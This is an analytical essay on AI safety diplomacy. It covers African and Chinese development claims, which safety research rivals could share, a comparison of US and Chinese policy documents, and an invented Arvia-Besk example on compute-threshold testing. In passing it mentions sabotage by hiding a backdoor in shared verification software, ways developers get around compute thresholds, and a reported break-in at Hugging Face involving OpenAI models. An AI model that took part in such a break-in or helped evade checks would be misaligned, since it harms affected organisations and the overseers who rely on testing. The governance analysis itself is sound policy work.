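The ratings are judgments about official language, which may differ from what a government does. Ethiopia's strategy, for example, scores well on safety, while its leaders' speeches score low. Still, the study, which used documents instead of checkbox answers, also found what the UN consultation did, that governments put development first.

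Iluobe and Selvan want this to change. They distinguish near-term harms, such as disinformation, from structural ones, such as the concentration of power in a few companies or the loss of human oversight, and they find that African governments have hardly addressed the structural ones. They argue that countries should work on safety even before they have solved their more urgent problems, because some of the harms are already happening and a country that waits may find that others have set the rules, a danger they call "governance dependency". Only one African country belongs to the international network of AI safety institutes.

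This reverses the usual form of the development claim. If safety rules can entrench a country's dependence, its government has a reason to help write them. A poor state might reasonably assign its few AI specialists to election fraud before rogue models, as Iluobe and Selvan partly concede. But sending an informed delegate to the meetings where others write the tests costs much less than building a laboratory.

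### Does China speak for these states?

China's use of the claim to development rights suits some of the interests of smaller states. Chinese companies publish strong models that anyone can adapt for free. In a UN speech in Shanghai, which UN India published, the speaker called China's open-source strategy "an enormous global success". Competition between suppliers also gives smaller states some bargaining power. Kazakhstan and El Salvador, whose ambassador was about to chair the Dialogue, both joined Pax Silica in June 2026. Three weeks later, Kazakhstan's president went to China's main AI conference in Shanghai.

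Governments like these would probably welcome the definition of digital sovereignty that China's ambassador, Jia Guide, offered in Geneva. He described it as the right to choose AI products "without being coerced into taking sides", according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China's Permanent Representative to the United Nations Office at Geneva* (2026). This is a customer's right, but Segun and colleagues use "sovereignty" to mean that Africans control their own infrastructure, and the Group of 77 asked for the capacity to develop and adapt AI. A country could choose freely between Huawei and Microsoft every year without gaining that control or capacity.

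The panel's figures also put China in an odd position. It signs statements against the concentration of computing power alongside countries that have almost none, but it has more than all other countries combined, excluding the United States. If Washington lifted its chip controls, China's share would probably grow, but Zambia would gain only if Chinese companies then sold it cheaper services or helped it build its own. Zambia and China jointly lead a group of states at the UN that promotes capacity-building. *China Calls for Stronger Intl Cooperation on AI*, from China's patent office, CNIPA, reports that a speaker at one of the group's meetings noted with approval that China produces about 60 percent of the world's AI patents. Okolo and Raji count the concentration of patents in China and the United States among the barriers facing other countries.

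China presents WAICO as its response to calls from the Global South. Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement in July 2026, but participants in a discussion reported by Tanner and colleagues said that few of the signatories were African and thought the organization offered no clear commitments. These remarks were anonymous and came from a meeting that an American think tank helped to run, so they should be treated with some caution. The WAIC conference statement does promise to help countries of the Global South build their own capacity. It also calls for fair competition among companies from all countries and for stable supply chains, both of which matter greatly to Chinese exporters.

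China's draft export controls of October 2026 are the hardest evidence to reconcile with the claim to development rights. China proposed them less than a year after the World Internet Conference's experts had criticized "some countries" for such controls. A hospital in Lusaka that has built a service on a Chinese model could keep its copy, but might have to wait for Beijing to license the model's successor. The draft allows automatic approval for open releases. In the final list, Beijing could turn that approval into a binding promise to developing countries, which would limit its own freedom for their benefit.

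## Which technical topics rivals can share

The 2023 guide for organizers recommended favouring technical sessions, but technical topics differ in how much they reveal to a rival and how political they are. Two studies from 2025 help to sort them. In one, researchers judged what a country could lose by working with a rival on various kinds of safety research. In the other, they compared American and Chinese documents to find subjects on which the two sides already seemed to agree. Saad Siddiqui of the Safe AI Forum helped to lead both studies. The forum runs the International Dialogues, so it has an interest in finding that rivals have something to discuss.

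### What cooperation gives away

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, considered four risks of joint work:

1. It could make the most advanced AI more capable, because some safety techniques also make models more useful.
2. It could help the rival in particular to catch up.
3. It could expose other secrets, such as weak points in a country's digital infrastructure.
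4. It could give the rival a chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

They then rated four areas of research against these risks.

| Area | Advances AI in general | Helps the rival catch up | Exposes other secrets | Gives a chance to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
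| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Verification means checking a claim, for example that a developer trained a model on a particular dataset. The parties can limit the check to facts they have agreed to share, so it need not reveal how to build a better model. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to the Open Skies Treaty, which lets countries fly over each other's territory, but only with certified sensors of an agreed resolution. The other two risks, leaked secrets and sabotage, are somewhat higher. Engineers may need to know a chip's design to build a checking mechanism into it, and an inspector in a data centre may see how its owners guard it. A partner who helps write the checking software could also hide a flaw in it and use that flaw to fake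 compliance. Publishing the code and paying outsiders to find flaws would make that harder.

Protocols are written procedures and standards, such as a common definition of an AI incident. Bucknall and colleagues rate every risk of cooperating on them as minimal, because the partners mostly write down what both already know and nobody needs access to a model.

Infrastructure covers shared computers and software tools. A computer cluster built for safety research can also be used to train a dangerous model. A partner can tamper with the cluster, and connecting it to national systems may reveal how those systems work. Some tools carry much less risk, including Inspect, the British government's software for testing models.

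Evaluations test what a model can do. To find out whether a model is dangerous, testers try to draw out its best performance, and the same techniques can make the model more useful. For example, telling a model to "think step by step" raised its scores on many tasks, and some developers have since added this to their models' standing instructions. Tests for weapons-related abilities also require specialist knowledge that governments keep secret, whereas tests for biased or false answers do not.

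Bucknall and colleagues conclude that verification and protocols suit rivals better than the other two areas, though they do not advise against trying those. They rated the areas by reasoning about what could go wrong, not by studying past leaks, and they leave the benefits of each area for others to study.

The ratings also leave out most of the politics. Bucknall and colleagues warn that protocols, which look safest in the table, could be more politicized than the other areas because states and companies use standards to advance their own interests. One protocol they suggest would set the thresholds at which a model poses an unacceptable risk. Two delegations can discuss such a threshold without revealing secrets and still disagree about how much risk is acceptable. An organizer who chose the area with the lowest ratings could therefore end up with the most political subject on the list.

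Even the choice of topic can reveal information. Guest and Williams (2024), in *Topics for track IIs*, point out that if one delegation keeps returning to AI-designed bioweapons, the other may infer, rightly or wrongly, that the first side's models have become better at biology. Their brief also explicitly sets a dispute aside. They write that they are unsure whether American export controls on China belong on a Track II agenda, and they leave the question out of scope.

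### Same words, different tests

*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compares 30 Chinese and 14 American documents collected in April 2024. These include regulations, draft laws, technical standards, company white papers and the papers that developers publish with new models. The researchers read them line by line in the original languages and labelled passages by type of risk and type of governance, using categories adapted from AGORA, a Georgetown University archive of AI policy documents. A passage could have several labels.

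This gave them 430 quotations. Two of the researchers then separately rated how far the two countries agreed in each category, and discussed their differences until they reached a common rating. "Strong" overlap meant that most or all of the material showed the same understanding, "moderate" meant that there were also important differences, and "weak" meant that most of the evidence showed different understandings or emphases.

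| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little information for users; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; bringing interested groups together |
| Moderate | Failure in unusual conditions; bias; systems nobody can explain; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Outside audits; licensing and registration; watermarking; evaluations; adversarial testing |
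| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure of information; controls on inputs; liability; pilot projects |

An editor checked samples of the labelling, but the team did not measure how often its members gave the same passage the same label, so another team might label some passages differently. The Chinese and American documents also come from different kinds of authors. Companies wrote 115 of the 241 Chinese quotations, while 161 of the 189 American ones come from the executive branch. Many of those 161 are from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump later rescinded. Some of the overlap is therefore between Chinese companies and an American administration that has left office.

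Agreement is strongest where governments give up least by agreeing, since none of them favours unreliable systems. It is weak on "controls on inputs", which are limits on the sale or use of data and computing power, including restrictions on chips. Siddiqui and colleagues mention the American export controls in their introduction but say they will analyse only the categories with strong or moderate agreement, which follows from their aim of finding promising topics. An organizer who builds an agenda from their results will therefore avoid the main dispute and learn nothing about it.

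In the moderate categories, the two countries often use one word for different things:

- **Evaluations:** The state academy CAICT tested how Chinese models handled hazardous chemicals under the heading of content security, alongside gambling and pornography. Biden's order was concerned with whether AI would make a chemical weapon easier to build than it already was with the internet.
- **Outside audits:** American documents treat them as an independent check on the developer. In a white paper by the Chinese company Alibaba, they are an option for a company that cannot do the evaluation itself.
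- **Registration:** Biden's order required reports from developers who used a great deal of computing power. Chinese rules require companies to file the algorithms of services that could influence public opinion or mobilize people.

Both governments could sign a statement in favour of evaluations, audits and registration without changing anything at home. Siddiqui and colleagues notice this problem. For example, they find it unclear whether both countries' stated wish to work with international partners amounts to any real overlap.

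A later comparison was even more hopeful. According to ICT4Peace's *New Report Finds Emerging AI Safety Convergence*, a July 2026 report by the Strategic Foresight Group found the United States, China and other powers converging on safeguards such as evaluation before deployment. Its evidence includes laws, which are more binding than white papers. But two laws can both require an "evaluation" and refer to different tests, as the earlier documents did.

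Neither of the 2025 studies could measure whether a discussion would change what a government does. Bucknall and colleagues did not measure how much a government would give up for a joint method, and Siddiqui and colleagues could not see positions that governments keep out of public documents. They acknowledge that common ground is not necessarily where dialogue would be most valuable, so a topic could do well in both studies and still not be worth three days of discussion.

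### A worked example: testing models above a compute threshold

Siddiqui and colleagues suggest that Track II meetings discuss compute thresholds. Suppose a meeting considers the proposal that developers must have any model trained with more than a set amount of computing tested before release. Engineers count this computing in floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. Several governments have used such thresholds, for different purposes:

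- Under the European Union's AI Act, a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to pose a systemic risk and its developer has extra duties, as *Beyond Training* (2026) explains.
- Biden's order required developers to report models above 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained on biological sequence data.
- China's draft export controls of October 2026 use 10^26 as one of three criteria for deciding which models need an export licence.

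The American order and the Chinese draft both use a threshold of 10^26, but the order would have required an American developer to inform its own government, while the draft would require a Chinese developer to get permission before sending a model abroad. If a joint statement endorsed only "a threshold of 10^26", readers could not tell which requirement its signatories wanted.

The proposal combines a factual question, a question of values and a question of distribution.

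Whether training compute predicts danger is a factual question. Developers often learn what a model can do only after training it, so *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) defends compute as a stand-in that regulators can use earlier. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) adds that there are fairly authoritative methods for measuring compute, and that data centre operators may be able to confirm the figure. But the report recommends against relying on compute alone, partly because compute does not reflect how people distribute and use a model.

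Developers can also get around a threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that a model can become more capable by doing more computing when it answers, that distillation can produce a comparable model with much less training, and that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 percent of the computing used to train the original model. According to *The Closing Window* (2026), a threshold works only if advanced models need large clusters that someone monitors and models trained below the threshold are not dangerous. Scientists can investigate whether both conditions hold.

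In an invented example, scientists from two rival countries, Arvia and Besk, test 40 AI models for the ability to help an untrained person break into a hospital's network. Arvia makes the best chips and restricts Besk's access to them. Besk's developers train with less computing power and publish their models.

| Operations used in training | Models from Arvia | Models from Besk | Dangerous models |
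|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 10^25 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| 10^25 to 10^26 | 2 | 10 | 3 |
| More than 10^26 | 7 | 1 | 6 |

With a line at 10^26 operations, regulators would test 8 models and catch 6 of the 10 dangerous ones. With a line at 10^25, they would test 20 and catch 9, but 11 of the tested models would be harmless, compared with 2 under the higher line. Scientists from both countries could settle such figures and update them every year. They could also work out how fast the line goes out of date. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, an ability that takes 10^26 operations now will take about 10^25 in two years.

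If the scientists interpreted the results differently, they could say so. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) describes how the UN's climate panel uses standard terms for degrees of likelihood and allows its reports to present alternative interpretations. A document that included the scientists' differing interpretations would be more useful to the two governments than a single sentence everyone could accept.

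The scientists might also improve the proposal, which requires a test before release, since a model can do harm earlier. OpenAI said in July 2026 that a combination of its models, including one it had not yet released, was behind a break-in at the AI model-sharing platform Hugging Face, the Californian public broadcaster KQED reported. Under California's current law, large developers must already send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks they find in their internal use of models, according to the text posted by the law firm Sidley. Scientists from Arvia and Besk could agree to move the test earlier without settling where the line should be.

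**How much risk is acceptable?** The lower cut-off would catch three more dangerous models but require testing twelve more. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the damage a break-in would do, the consequences of a delay, and how each country weighs the two. Deciding what counts as "dangerous" in the table involves the same kind of choice as setting the Beijing red lines did. The scientists could publish each model's score, leave the cut-off to their governments, and say openly that they have set this question aside.

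With the higher testing threshold, seven of the eight tested models come from Arvia, while with the lower one, eleven of the twenty come from Besk. Arvia therefore has a commercial reason to prefer the lower threshold and can defend it by pointing to the additional dangerous models it catches. Besk has a commercial reason to prefer the higher one and can point to the harmless models it spares from testing. Both arguments would be true, and the threshold could become a proxy for the commercial dispute, much as the inspection quota became a proxy for access to Soviet territory.

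American politics offers examples of this. California's law puts heavier duties on developers above a revenue threshold. The California State Assembly's analysis of the bill reports that legislators raised the threshold from $100 million to $500 million to address opponents' concerns, not because of new evidence about risk. In November 2026 David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, objected to a proposed federal threshold of 10^25 FLOPs because smaller developers would struggle more with the costs, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Sacks may be right about the costs, but measuring danger better would not settle who should pay them.

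The two countries also have to agree on who does the testing. If Arvia's laboratory tests Besk's models, Besk has to give a rival access to them, which carries the risks that Bucknall and colleagues saw in joint evaluations. If each country tests its own models, each has to trust the other's results. Scientists could help by developing audits whose results outsiders can verify.

They could not make up for a government that keeps its tests secret. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) recommends that the state set the standards and that independent testers check models throughout training, development and deployment. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the White House, by contrast, has chosen not to publish its framework for evaluating advanced models. If Arvia also kept its framework secret,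 it could sincerely agree with Besk on "testing before release", but nobody in Besk would know whether the two countries were testing for the same thing.

Besk also worries that the records proving a model falls below the line could help Arvia trace chips that reached Besk despite the restrictions. Location-reporting chips raise a similar worry for China. Scientists could try to design a check that shows only whether a training run crossed the line, much as the Open Skies Treaty limited the sensors on observation flights. That would make the rule less risky for Besk, but it would not settle whether Arvia should sell it the chips.

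### What a facilitator could ask

Suppose the scientists from Arvia and Besk are ready to sign a sentence: "Developers should have powerful models tested before release." A facilitator who wants to know what it hides could ask five questions, putting the first two to each delegation separately and in writing:

1. A company in Besk trained a model with 4 × 10^25 operations and wants to publish it for download. What does this sentence require the company to do?
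2. Who decides whether the model has passed, and what happens if it fails?
3. What test result would persuade you to move the line?
4. Would you choose the same line if the other country's companies owned the models that fall just above it?
5. What have we agreed not to discuss, and may we print that in the statement?

If the delegations answer the first two questions differently, the sentence hides a disagreement. They can still set that disagreement aside openly by adding a sentence such as, "We did not agree on who should do the testing, and we did not discuss who may buy advanced chips." The third and fourth questions help detect a proxy dispute. Someone who cannot name any result that would move the line, or who would move it if the companies had different owners, is probably arguing about something other than danger.

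Matching answers may mean only that both delegations are being cautious or following instructions. The question about a particular model helps because a ministry is less likely to have prepared an answer to it. Refusing to print the list of omissions does not prove bad faith, since a scientist from Besk could lose their job for mentioning chips in a public document. If a delegation refuses, the facilitator can suggest a narrower sentence that both sides understand in the same way: "We agree on how to measure whether a model helps someone break into a hospital's network."
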